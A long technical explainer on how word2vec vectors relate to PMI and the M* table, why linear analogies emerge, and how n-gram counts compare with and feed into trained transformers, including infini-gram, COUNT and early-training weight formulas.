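Most pairs of words never occur together in a given text, so most entries in the PMI table are the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The usual fix was positive PMI, which replaces every negative entry with zero. Levy and Goldberg give the intuitive reason that people easily think of "snow" as going with "Canada", but rarely think of "desert" as a word that doesn't. Kenyon-Dean objects that positive PMI has little theoretical justification and throws away most of the co-occurrence data.

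Levy and Goldberg compared word2vec with two alternatives on 1.5 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) of Wikipedia. One used the rows of the positive PMI table directly, after subtracting log k, and the other compressed that table to 1,000 dimensions with the singular value decomposition. They tried three values of k for each method. At the best value, the compressed table was slightly better than word2vec at measuring word similarity. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.691, compared with 0.666 for word2vec, on one test and 0.735, compared with 0.716, on another. But on grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", accuracy was 62.7% for word2vec and 44.8% for the compressed table.

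Levy and Goldberg also measured how close each method came to the lowest possible loss. With k = 1, the uncompressed table came within 0.0001% of it, and word2vec with 1,000 dimensions came within 7.4%. The uncompressed table still answered fewer grammatical analogies than word2vec at every k, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee more useful vectors. They suspected that word2vec did better because it gives more weight to frequent pairs, including those with the articles and auxiliary verbs that reveal a word's grammatical form.

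### From the word2vec loss to M\*

Karkada and colleagues approximated the loss first and then found the best short vectors for the approximation, rather than minimising the exact loss and then compressing the answer. They also used a single table of vectors for both positions, so the score of a pair is x = wᵢ·wⱼ.

The first step replaces the curve log(1 + e⁻ˣ) with a parabola that fits it near x = 0. The parabola is log 2 − x/2 + x²/8, and dropping the constant and doubling the rest gives x²/4 − x. At x = 1 the original curve is at 0.313 and the parabola at 0.318. Farther out they separate, because the original keeps falling toward zero as x grows, while the parabola bottoms out at x = 2 and then rises. For a false pair the signs reverse, giving x²/4 + x, with the lowest point at −2. (Karkada and colleagues call the approximation quartic because x is itself a product of two weights, so x²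 contains products of four.)

With one negative sample per real pair, the approximate loss for words i and j is

Pᵢⱼ(x²/4 − x) + PᵢPⱼ(x²/4 + x).

Completing the square turns this into

¼(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)(x − M\*ᵢⱼ)² + a constant,

where

M\*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The best score is now M\* instead of PMI. M\* is an average of 2 and −2, weighted by how often the combination appears as a real pair and as a false one. For the two words in the example, M\* is 0.0014/0.0013, or about 1.08, compared with a PMI of 1.20. If the words never co-occur, PMI is minus infinity and M\* is −2. If they co-occur a hundred times less often than chance, PMI is −4.6 and M\* is −1.96.

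M\* can be calculated from PMI alone, as 2 tanh(PMI/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. M\* and PMI are almost equal near zero. Karkada and colleagues give the series PMI = M\* + M\*³/12 + M\*⁵/80 and so on. The two tables therefore contain the same information about the text, but M\* compresses extreme values.

Each pair's squared error still has the weight Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ, which is far larger for the pair "the" and "of" than for most pairs. Karkada and colleagues divide each pair's loss by this weight so that every pair counts equally. Word2vec randomly skips very common words for a similar reason, but this is a milder correction. The total loss is then, up to a constant, a quarter of the summed squared difference between the table of inner products and M\*. Minimising this difference gives the scaled leading eigenvectors described earlier, one for each of the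 d dimensions.

In the earlier two-word table, the leading eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71) and its eigenvalue is 3. Multiplying the eigenvector by the square root of 3 gives each word the one-dimensional vector 1.22, so every inner product is 1.5, as in the compressed table. The solution requires the d leading eigenvalues to be positive or zero, because a table of inner products among a single set of vectors can't have negative eigenvalues. For 10,000 Wikipedia words, 4,795 eigenvalues meet this condition, which is more than enough for 200-dimensional vectors.

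### Learning one eigenvector at a time

Karkada and colleagues also solved for the path that training takes to this solution. Suppose the vectors start small and already lie along the eigenvectors. Let s be the singular value of the vectors along one eigenvector, so that s² measures how strongly they express it, and let λ be its eigenvalue. With suitable units of time and infinitely small steps, s² grows at the rate

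s²(λ − s²).

At first s² grows exponentially, because λ − s² is almost equal to λ. Growth slows as s² approaches λ, and the result is an S-shaped curve. Starting from s₀, it gets halfway to λ after a time of about

(1/λ) ln(λ/s₀²).

Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues are learned much sooner. In the two-word table, with s₀ = 0.01, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 3 is halfway learned at time 3.4 and the one with eigenvalue 1 at time 9.2. At time 3.4, the second eigenvector has reached only 0.003 of its final strength. The loss therefore falls in steps, one for each eigenvector.

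Actual training starts from random vectors that aren't aligned with the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues argue that if the starting vectors are small enough, they align with the eigenvectors before they grow noticeably, and then follow the same curves. They leave a fully rigorous argument to later work, but their trained models followed the predicted curves closely, even with random batches and larger starting vectors.

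Stopping early therefore leaves out the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so a large model stopped early resembles a smaller model trained to the end. In the earlier one-weight example, stopping early was instead equivalent to a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weight.

On Wikipedia, the first eigenvectors correspond to broad topics. The words closest to the first are common names such as "David" and "Frank", which suggests biography. Those closest to the second include "government" and "council", and those closest to the third are geographical, such as "bay" and "road". By the hundredth, the closest words, such as "doctor", "bar" and "oregon", have no obvious theme.

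### The comparison on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues compared the methods using 200-dimensional vectors, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the same 2 billion words of Wikipedia. The Google analogy test consists of questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Each method's answer is the word whose vector is nearest to king − man + woman, excluding the three words in the question. MEN and WordSim353 contain pairs of words that people have rated for similarity, and the score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the inner products of the paired words' vectors.

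| Method | Google analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Approximate loss, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M\*, factorised | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Positive PMI, factorised | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, factorised | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The vectors computed from M\* come within 1.7 points of word2vec on analogies. They score slightly higher than vectors trained on the approximate loss, so the remaining gap seems to come from the changes to the loss rather than the lack of gradient descent.

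The top four methods score nearly the same on the similarity tests. WordSim353 has only 353 pairs, so chance could easily move a correlation by 0.03, which is more than the spread among those four. Positive PMI was already good enough for judging similarity, and the advantage of M\* is in the analogies, where it gains almost 16 points.

The match extends to the vectors themselves. Karkada and colleagues compared the main directions along which the words vary in each model. The directions in word2vec overlapped closely with those in the model trained on the approximate loss, though some were in a different order. They overlapped less with those from positive PMI. The close overlap is nearly a match in weights, if rotations of the vectors are ignored.

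Word2vec might have scored higher than 68.0% with other settings. Karkada and colleagues used one negative sample per real pair to keep the comparison fair, though Mikolov and colleagues recommended about five for large collections. When Levy and Goldberg raised the number from 1 to 15, word2vec's accuracy on the Google analogies rose from 54.0% to 61.9%, but their set-up differed from Karkada and colleagues' in other ways, so the gain might not carry over. Karkada and colleagues' vocabulary of 10,000 words covers only 53% of the analogy pairs, so their result applies mostly to common words.

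Computing the vectors by constructing and factorising M\* took about ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Training took about two hours on similar hardware, though the runs in the table took twelve because they used a much lower learning rate.

Raw PMI fails even though M\* contains the same information. A least-squares fit gives the most weight to the largest errors, and in the PMI table those are at the huge negative entries for words that rarely or never appear together. These entries are also unreliable, because one chance co-occurrence can change minus infinity to an ordinary number. The entries of M\* never go below −2, so it doesn't have this problem. Karkada and colleagues add that training doesn't get near the PMI solution anyway, because the exact loss is so flat around its minimum that the vectors are still far from it when training ends.

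### Why king − man + woman is close to queen

Word2vec's vectors form analogies even though its loss has no term for them. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives these analogies from a simple model of which words occur together. The model represents each word as a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not and male or female. Each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence ratio Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. In the simplest case, the factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength.

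Let royalty have strength 0.6 and gender 0.2. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each PMI has one part for royalty and one for gender. The column of the table that shows each word's association with "king" is:

| Word | Ratio | PMI | M\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.92 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| man | 0.48 | −0.73 | −0.70 |
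| woman | 0.32 | −1.14 | −1.03 |
| queen | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| king − man + woman | 1.76 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

With PMI, the analogy is exact. In every column, subtracting "man" from "king" cancels the gender part and leaves the effect of royalty, which equals "queen" minus "woman". With the raw ratio, the analogy is far from exact because the effect of royalty depends on gender. The analogy nearly holds with M\*, which is close to PMI here.

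The same structure explains why short vectors are enough. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 entries, but Korchinski and colleagues prove that the PMI table has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, one more than the number of attributes. The eigenvectors add up attributes, so analogies between attributes become analogies between vectors. A table of raw ratios has further eigenvectors for products of attributes, and including some of them distorts the parallelogram that the four words in an analogy should form.

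Korchinski and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia text, the logarithm of the ratio gave more accurate analogies than the raw ratio. They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, so a pair that never co-occurs gets about −4.6 instead of minus infinity. This suggests that raw PMI does badly because of its extreme entries, not because of the logarithm itself.

The model also explains an odd result from 2020. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed from the training text every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies still worked. In the eight-attribute model, each word has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone, so removing all these pairs changes 256 of the 65,536 entries. Gender still affects the entries for all the other words, and the leading eigenvectors barely change. When Korchinski and colleagues erased the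 matching entries from the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell only slightly. The model's analogies also still work well with twelve attributes and only 15% of the possible words, which leaves over 97% of the table missing.

Earlier explanations needed stronger assumptions. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, for example, treat text as a random walk through a space of meanings that looks the same in every direction. Korchinski and colleagues object that the PMI table would then have many identical eigenvalues, whereas the real ones are spread widely. Their own model is also a simplification, because a word such as "bank" has several meanings and attributes in real language are not all independent.

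Real analogies are noisier than the model's. Karkada and colleagues studied about 30 pairs of words with the same relation, such as "went" and "going", and found that the vector differences within each pair looked like one shared direction plus random noise. A few leading eigenvectors supplied most of the shared direction, and beyond a certain point further dimensions mostly added noise. Accuracy often held up anyway, because adding dimensions also spreads words farther apart, leaving fewer wrong answers near the right one.

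### How much the formula owes to training

Because M\* came from studying training, its success is weaker evidence that counting alone could have produced such good vectors. Karkada and colleagues also modelled the equal weighting on word2vec's treatment of common words. Even Levy and Goldberg borrowed from word2vec when they factorised PMI tables. Researchers commonly scaled each dimension by its full singular value, but Levy and Goldberg used the square root because word2vec treats its two tables of vectors alike. They found that this worked much better, although others had already experimented with different powers.

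On the other hand, the formula uses no trained weights. PMI and matrix factorisation are both older than word2vec, and M\* is a fixed function of PMI that someone could have tried simply to reduce the extreme values. The scores give a rough idea of what the analysis of word2vec added. Positive PMI, which owes little to word2vec apart from the square roots, reaches 50.6% on analogies and nearly ties on similarity. The formula for M\*, which people happened to find by studying how word2vec trains, adds another 16 points on analogies.

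The theory also doesn't cover standard word2vec, which has separate tables for the two positions, because Karkada and colleagues' solution requires the two tables to be the same. With separate tables, one can stretch or skew the first and undo the change in the second without affecting any score, so the loss alone does not determine the word vectors. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* extends the result to this case by starting the second table as a rotated copy of the first. Training then keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, including negative ones, which make up about half of the total on Wikipedia.

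The equal weighting is a second restriction. The formula also works if a pair's weight is the product of one number for each word, but not for weights in general. Karkada and colleagues tested the approximate loss and the equal weighting separately in word2vec, on a smaller collection of text. The approximate loss hardly altered the course of learning, except that it stopped the weights from drifting upward late in training. The equal weighting made the eigenvectors appear in clearly separate steps, whereas in ordinary word2vec they mix slightly.

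The models were also small by current standards, and Karkada and colleagues did not compare them with GloVe, another popular method. Kenyon-Dean shows that GloVe also approximates a version of PMI. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that the theory describes the order in which eigenvectors appear but doesn't directly track how the directions for a concept, such as those from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen", become parallel during training.

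Other researchers have nonetheless begun to use the formula in place of training. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) computes all of its word vectors from the eigenvectors of M\*, after centring the table. *Symmetry in language statistics* and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* use such vectors to explain circles and hierarchies in the representations of larger language models.

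## N-gram tables compared with trained language models

The word vectors in the last section come from counts of which words occur near each other, in any order. Counts that keep the order can be used to predict text directly. An n-gram is a run of n words. An n-gram model uses counts of how often each run occurs in a collection of text to predict each word from the n − 1 words before it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces the idea to Claude Shannon. Large language models also predict the next word, but with trained weights, so both kinds of model can be tested on the same task.

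### Counting the next word

An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word w after a history h as

count(h, w) / count(h).

If "sat on the" occurs 20 times and "floor" comes next in 10 of them, a 4-gram model gives "floor" a probability of 0.5. The usual loss for language models is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. For a model that uses only the last n − 1 words, the count ratios minimise this loss exactly on the text they come from. These ratios are weights computed in closed form, and training the same model could at best match them. A trained network can do better mainly by using more context, or by predicting more accurately after word sequences that are rare or absent in the text.

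N-gram models with a small n lose important context. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the example "London is the biggest city in", where a 3-gram model predicts the next word from only "city in", without "London". A larger n keeps more context, but most long runs of words don't occur even once in any collection of text, so the book puts the realistic limit at an n of 4 or 5. Storage is also a problem. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens (the words and word-pieces that language models read) would fill 28 terabytes of disk.

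Rare histories also lead to zero probabilities. If "bench" never follows "sat on the" in the collection, the model gives it a probability of zero after those words, and both the loss and the perplexity on any text containing "sat on the bench" are infinite. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) defines perplexity as e raised to the average loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1.

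The standard remedy is backoff, which means using a shorter history when the longer one has no answer. "Stupid backoff", which Thorsten Brants and colleagues described in 2007, multiplies the score by 0.4 for each word it drops. Suppose "on the" occurs 500 times, with "bench" next in 10 of them. The score for "bench" after "sat on the" is then

0.4 × 10/500 = 0.008.

Suppose "sofa" never follows "on the" either, but follows "the" in 20 cases out of 10,000. Its score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 20/10,000, or 0.00032. These scores aren't true probabilities, because they add up to more than 1. The scores of the words that do follow "sat on the" already add up to 1, and "bench" and "sofa" add to that total. More careful methods, such as Katz backoff, lower the scores of the observed words so that the total is 1.

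### Infini-gram

In 2024 Liu and colleagues removed the limit on n by searching the text itself instead of using a table. They used a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the string "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The endings that start with "ana" are next to each other, so finding the first and last of them is enough to count the 2 occurrences of "ana". They built such indexes for 5 trillion tokens, and on one with 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase of any length took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

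To predict a token, infini-gram finds the longest run of tokens just before it that occurs in the collection, and counts the tokens that followed that run. Liu and colleagues tested this on held-out documents from the Pile, a large mix of English text, after removing training documents that overlapped with them. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the true next token a probability above 0.5. A 5-gram model was correct for 29% of tokens and infini-gram for 47%. When the matching run was at least 15 tokens long, infini-gram was correct more than 75% of the time.

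These figures are respectable for a method that only looks things up, but they somewhat overstate how well it predicts. For more than half of the tokens, the matching run had only one continuation in the whole collection, and infini-gram gave that continuation a probability of 1. It was right about three quarters of the time. Otherwise it gave the true token a probability of zero, which happened for at least one token in eight overall. Liu and colleagues therefore didn't calculate a perplexity for infini-gram alone. They found it good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names that had already begun, but poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name.

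The n-gram model was more useful in combination with a trained model. Averaging its probabilities with those of Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, lowered perplexity on the Pile from 4.65 to 3.95. Some of this gain could come from text that Llama-2 had not seen. But GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile, also improved, from 6.51 to 5.85, when combined with counts from the Pile, so it had not learned everything that counting finds in the same text. Lower perplexity did not mean better writing, however. In Liu and colleagues' preliminary tests, the n-gram model sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, and the combined model then went off topic.

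N-gram models can equal trained ones when both are small. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Huayang Li and colleagues in which an n-gram model built on about 100 million tokens was competitive with a small neural model. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It compared several kinds of model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and gave every model the same number of preceding tokens. Raw counts, infini-gram and other classical estimators fell well behind transformers within about eight tokens of context. The paper's own "tree-gram" model, which combines neighbouring tokens in pairs, then combines the results, and so on, kept up with the transformers to about that point. But it gets its weights from gradient descent, so its success doesn't show that counting works. Because the stories are simple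 and the context was equal, the classical models probably fell behind because they handle token sequences that are rare or absent in the training data poorly.

*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers predicted text less well than count-based methods did when the text was generated by an n-gram model with arbitrary probabilities. In such text, the next-word probabilities after one sequence of words are unrelated to those after another. In English, by contrast, "the tired dog" and "the weary dog" have similar continuations. A network that represents the two phrases similarly can use what it learned about one to predict what follows the other, while an n-gram table has to count the continuations of each separately.

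### How often n-gram rules agree with a transformer

A model can predict text worse than a transformer and still explain many of the transformer's predictions. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested this with a family of counting rules. Each rule keeps each recent token, drops it, or lets any token stand in its place. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows the exact phrase, another drops "tired" and counts what follows "the dog", and a third counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog". With up to seven tokens of context, this gives 378 rules.

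For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both gave the highest probability to the same token. The transformers had 160 million weights for TinyStories and 1.4 billion for Wikipedia, and the test texts were not in their training data.

| Compared with the transformer's top prediction | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
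| One fixed backoff rule | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best number of recent tokens, chosen each time | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best of all 378 rules, chosen each time | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| The actual next token | 69.6% | 54.9% |

The high figures in the third row depend on hindsight, because Nguyen selected each rule after seeing the transformer's answer. Hindsight helps even with much simpler rules. The second row uses the same runs of recent tokens as the backoff rule, but choosing how many to use after seeing the transformer's answer adds about nine points. The fixed backoff rule is the only one in the table that could replace the transformer, and it disagrees with the transformer on almost half of the tokens or more.

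Nguyen says the rules describe the transformer's predictions but don't explain them, because there is no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. With enough rules, one would always match the transformer's top token by luck, so Nguyen also measured the distance between the best rule's probabilities and the transformer's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On TinyStories, the average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. Even with seven tokens, the best rule typically places about a quarter of its probability on different tokens than the transformer does.

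Nguyen trained the same network five times, each time with the data in a different order. Some n-gram rule usually came close to the networks' probabilities where the five runs gave similar ones, even for contexts that were rare in the training data, but no single rule could fit all five runs where they differed. The predictions that were stable across runs therefore look much more like the result of counting than the average agreement suggests. In another test, a transformer that could see only one token of context came much closer to the 2-gram ratios than one with full context, as expected if those ratios are the best prediction one token allows.

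van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, describe a narrow case in which simple counts do very well. They gave models the start of a sentence, "In 1960 there" or the same with another year, and found the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became likelier than "was" or "were". They then counted what follows the same words in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first stage of training, the switch came in 2020 by the counts, in 2021 for the smaller model and in 2022 for the larger. The second stage used different data, and the switch moved to 2024 by the counts and to 2023 and 2024 for the models. The full probabilities for the five verbs were also close. This is nearly a match in function, though only for one phrase, which is common enough in the data for the counts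 to be reliable.

Agreement with simple counts seems to decline as models grow. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares 5-gram scores from Wikipedia with the predictions of EleutherAI's Pythia models for the missing last words of sentences. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for the model with 2.8 billion. In Nguyen's tests on TinyStories, however, the best of the 378 rules matched about 78% of top predictions at every size from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights. The texts and models differ, but one possible reason is that choosing among hundreds of rules gives enough flexibility to hide a decline.

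### Simple statistics first

N-gram tables match transformers much better early in training than late. The usual explanation is that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones, a tendency called the distributional simplicity bias. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this for images and text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*.

For images, the simplest statistics are the mean of each pixel and the covariances between pixels. Belrose and colleagues altered photographs of one class, such as airplanes, just enough to give them the means and covariances of another, such as birds. The altered photographs still looked like their original class to people, but after about 1,000 training steps, one kind of network assigned over 40% of them to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. This effect faded later in training as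 the networks came to rely on more complex patterns.

For text, the corresponding statistics are n-gram frequencies, and Belrose and colleagues proved that the correspondence is exact. Networks receive each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token it is. Take texts of two tokens, and multiply the entry for "first token is *a*" by the entry for "second token is *b*". The product is 1 if the text is "ab" and 0 otherwise, so its average over all texts is the frequency of "ab". Averages of single entries are therefore 1-gram frequencies, averages of products of two are 2-gram frequencies, and so on. (The formal result also includes pairs with a gap between them.)

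Their argument for why simple statistics are learned first is less secure. They expand the loss as a sum in which each term multiplies one such average by a slope of the loss. The terms for products of many entries start out very small, so Belrose and colleagues expect training to reduce the larger terms first. They support this intuition with experiments but don't prove it. Karkada and colleagues have a similar result for word vectors, where the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues appear first, but they also have an equation that gives the timing.

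In the main experiment on text, Belrose and colleagues generated artificial text from 1-gram and 2-gram models of the Pile. This text matched the Pile's frequencies of single words or of adjacent pairs, and was otherwise random. They then measured how well saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training predicted it. The loss reached a low point somewhere between steps 64 and 256, earlier for 1-gram text than for 2-gram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, because the models had begun to predict structure that the artificial text didn't have.

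After that, the loss fell again in the larger models, which by then could apparently pick up the text's unusual statistics while reading it. In the model with 12 billion weights, predictions of 2-gram text improved from the start of a passage to its end, but only in copies from after step 8,000. A table with fixed entries can't improve this way, because it makes the same predictions for a given history wherever that history occurs.

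In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) asked whether the order depends on the type of network. They trained transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Including existing models, they had 1,418 saved copies to test. For tens of thousands of words in sentences that weren't in the training data, they correlated the log probability each copy gave the word with the word's stupid-backoff scores for n from 1 to 5.

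In all three designs, correlation with 1-gram scores peaked first, then correlation with 2-gram scores, and so on. As correlation with longer n-grams rose, correlation with shorter ones fell, and this drop was larger in larger models. From step 80 onward, the three designs correlated with each other at 0.93 or more, so the data seem to matter more than the architecture in this respect.

Michaelov and colleagues also found that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the preceding words could together account for up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, though that was the highest figure among many copies. Log-probabilities differ enormously between common and rare words, so a formula can explain most of their variance and still often choose the wrong word from a few plausible ones.

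### After the trigram stage

It is hard to say what models learn after short n-grams, because nobody knows the full statistics of English. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) instead uses artificial languages, for which the best possible loss at each stage can be calculated.

Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which splits into two or three new symbols according to a list of rules. Each of these splits again, and after a third round the result is a sentence of 8 to 27 visible symbols. Every level has eight possible symbols. The transformer receives all but the last symbol of a sentence and predicts the last one. Parley tested it on sentences in which every split was three-way. There are more than 10¹⁶ such sentences, too many to memorise, and only about one in 8,000 training sentences was of this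 kind.

A model that gave the eight symbols equal probability would have a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. Parley's formula for a model limited to trigrams (3-grams) gives about 1.21, and the transformer's loss first levelled off near this value. The last two symbols alone don't determine whether they form a group of three with the missing symbol, or whether only the final two of the three belong together. If all three were known to form a group, about two symbols would be possible and the loss would be ln 2, or 0.69. The transformer reached this second level once it could recognise the group just before the last one, which indicated how the sentence was divided.

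In the next two stages, the transformer used two levels of the rules and then all three. Parley trained simple linear classifiers to read the hidden symbols from the network's features, and found that the symbol required for each stage became readable during that stage. The role of the layers also changed. At the trigram stage, only the first few affected the prediction, but by the end, the first half computed the hidden symbols and the second half used them to narrow down the answer. This resembles the standard inside–outside algorithm, which builds up all the possible groupings and then discards those that don't fit the rest of the sentence.

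Someone who knew the rules could run this algorithm and get the best possible predictions without training anything. An n-gram table can't supply the rules directly, because they concern symbols that never appear in the text, but simple statistics of the data may be enough to find them. Parley cites an earlier proof that, for the related task of identifying a sentence's first hidden symbol, a procedure can learn the rules by grouping symbols by their correlations, one layer at a time. Whether this also works for predicting the next symbol is an open question, and real languages are much less tidy than these.

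### COUNT

If training begins by learning short n-grams, it may take less compute to count them in advance and give the network the result. *The Count* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, October 2026) does this with a method called COUNT.

COUNT uses n-gram counts from Dolma 3, a training corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. For each common history of one to six tokens, a table stores the most likely next tokens and their stupid-backoff scores. When the model reads a token, COUNT looks up the stored histories that end at that token and takes the eight highest-scoring next tokens for each.

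COUNT then converts the scores into a vector that the network can use. A transformer's readout has one unembedding vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a possible next token by the inner product of that token's vector with its final features. COUNT multiplies the unembedding vector of each likely continuation by the continuation's score, adds up the results and averages over the histories. It adds the resulting vector to the current token's input embedding, before the first layer.

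In the earlier example, "floor" followed "sat on the" in half of the cases. Let "mat" follow in a quarter, and suppose that COUNT keeps only these two continuations and this one history. If their unembedding vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2), the sum is

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2) = (0.5, 0.5).

If the embedding of "the" is (0.3, −0.1), the first layer receives (0.8, 0.4). The actual method also rescales this vector. The network's input then includes information about what usually comes next, in the form the network already uses for its own predictions, and the network can learn when to use that information and when to ignore it.

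Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1 billion weights, with and without COUNT. A standard transformer would need 46 to 89% more compute to match the loss of one with COUNT on ordinary text, according to their fitted curves. It would need 6 to 56% more to match the loss on the correct answers in question-answering, coding and similar tasks, so the counts seem to help less there. The largest table took up 797 gigabytes, but it fits in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on its graphics processors. Training with COUNT ran at 93 to 98% of normal speed.

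The comparison is equal in compute but not in data. The largest model was trained on at most about 51 billion tokens, while the counts cover the whole corpus, which is over 100 times larger. That advantage is fair in practice, because counting a corpus takes far less compute than training on it. But it means the gain doesn't measure how much better counting is at extracting information from the same text.

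Tuning could also account for some of the gain. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) studied Chorus, a related method whose n-gram tables contain trained vectors instead of counts. Choosing the best learning rate separately for models with and without the tables reduced Chorus's advantage by 34 to 54%. Kocur notes that the COUNT experiments used one training recipe for both kinds of model. The same reduction may not apply to COUNT, because Chorus is a different method and Kocur tested it only on Polish text from before 1918. Still, 46 to 89% could well be too high.

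The table contains ordinary counts, so one can replace it without retraining the model. Magnusson and colleagues built tables of about 80 gigabytes from mathematical, biomedical and legal texts and mixed their scores with those of the general table, giving the new table a weight of one quarter. Average loss fell on tasks in all three fields. Average accuracy rose in mathematics and law, but results in biomedicine were mixed. The model still did better than the standard transformer when they swapped in a general table less than a tenth of the original size. Tables of trained vectors are harder to replace because their entries are meaningful only within the network they were trained with.

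COUNT is still far from a language model with computed weights, because gradient descent sets every weight in the transformer, including the unembedding vectors that the counts multiply. The table replaces only some of the learning about which tokens usually follow a short phrase. The trained layers have to learn the rest, and they also make the counts more useful, since every layer can correct counts supplied at the input. When Magnusson and colleagues instead mixed the counts into a standard transformer's output, as infini-gram does, the counts could only shift the final probabilities. The improvement was smaller, and including this mixing during training didn't help.

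## Predicting a transformer's weights from its training text

Im and colleagues derived formulas for what every weight in a simplified transformer will be early in training. Their formula for the output matrix is based on how often each token follows another. COUNT, by contrast, only gives a transformer extra statistics to use.

### The weights of a simplified transformer

The simplified transformer has no feed-forward layers and doesn't compress tokens into short vectors, so every matrix has one row and one column per token. A person can read the entries directly as associations between tokens.

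In each layer, a single attention matrix replaces the usual query and key matrices. It scores how relevant each token so far is to the current one. Position weights adjust each score according to how far back the token is. The value matrix determines what each token contributes to the current token's vector. The output matrix is the network's readout.

Suppose all these weights start at zero, so the model gives every token the same probability. The value matrix affects predictions only through the output matrix, so its gradient contains the output matrix as a factor and is zero at first. The gradients for the attention and position weights contain both matrices as factors, so they are also zero at first. The first step of gradient descent therefore changes only the output matrix. The value matrix starts to change at the second step, and the attention and position weights start to change at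 the third.

While the predictions stay close to uniform guessing, the errors hardly change, so each step adds nearly the same table to the output matrix. With learning rate η, the weights after s steps are approximately

output = sη B̄

value = ½s(s − 1)η² Φ̄ᵀB̄ᵀ

attention = cη⁴ Q̄,

where c is 2 after three steps, 11 after four and 35 after five. B̄, Φ̄ and Q̄ are tables of statistics of the text. These expressions are called leading terms because they have the lowest powers of η. The remaining terms are small as long as sη is small. The position weights follow the same pattern as attention, with distances in place of pairs of tokens. Small random starting weights give nearly the same result, and the formulas are identical for every layer.

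### Three statistics of a four-word text

Im and colleagues build all of these tables from three statistics. The text "go left go right", with its three-word vocabulary, is enough to illustrate all three. The model receives "go", "left" and "go", and has to predict "left", "go" and "right" respectively.

The bigram table B̄ records which word comes next. "Go" makes up two thirds of the inputs, and "left" follows it half the time, so the pair "go left" has a share of 1/3. Uniform guessing would give the pair a third of 2/3, or 2/9. The pair's entry in B̄ is the difference, 1/9.

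| B̄: current word | next is "go" | next is "left" | next is "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | −2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| left | 2/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |
| right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry of the interchangeability table, B̄ᵀB̄, compares two columns of B̄ by their inner product. The columns for "left" and "right" are identical because both words follow "go", and their entry is 2/81. The entry for "left" and "go" is −4/81. In TinyStories, this statistic associates "happy" with "sad" and "excited".

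The context table Φ̄ covers everything that came earlier, not only the last word. Before "right", two thirds of the words are "go" and one third are "left". Averaging such shares over the three predictions, then centring each column so that it adds up to zero, gives:

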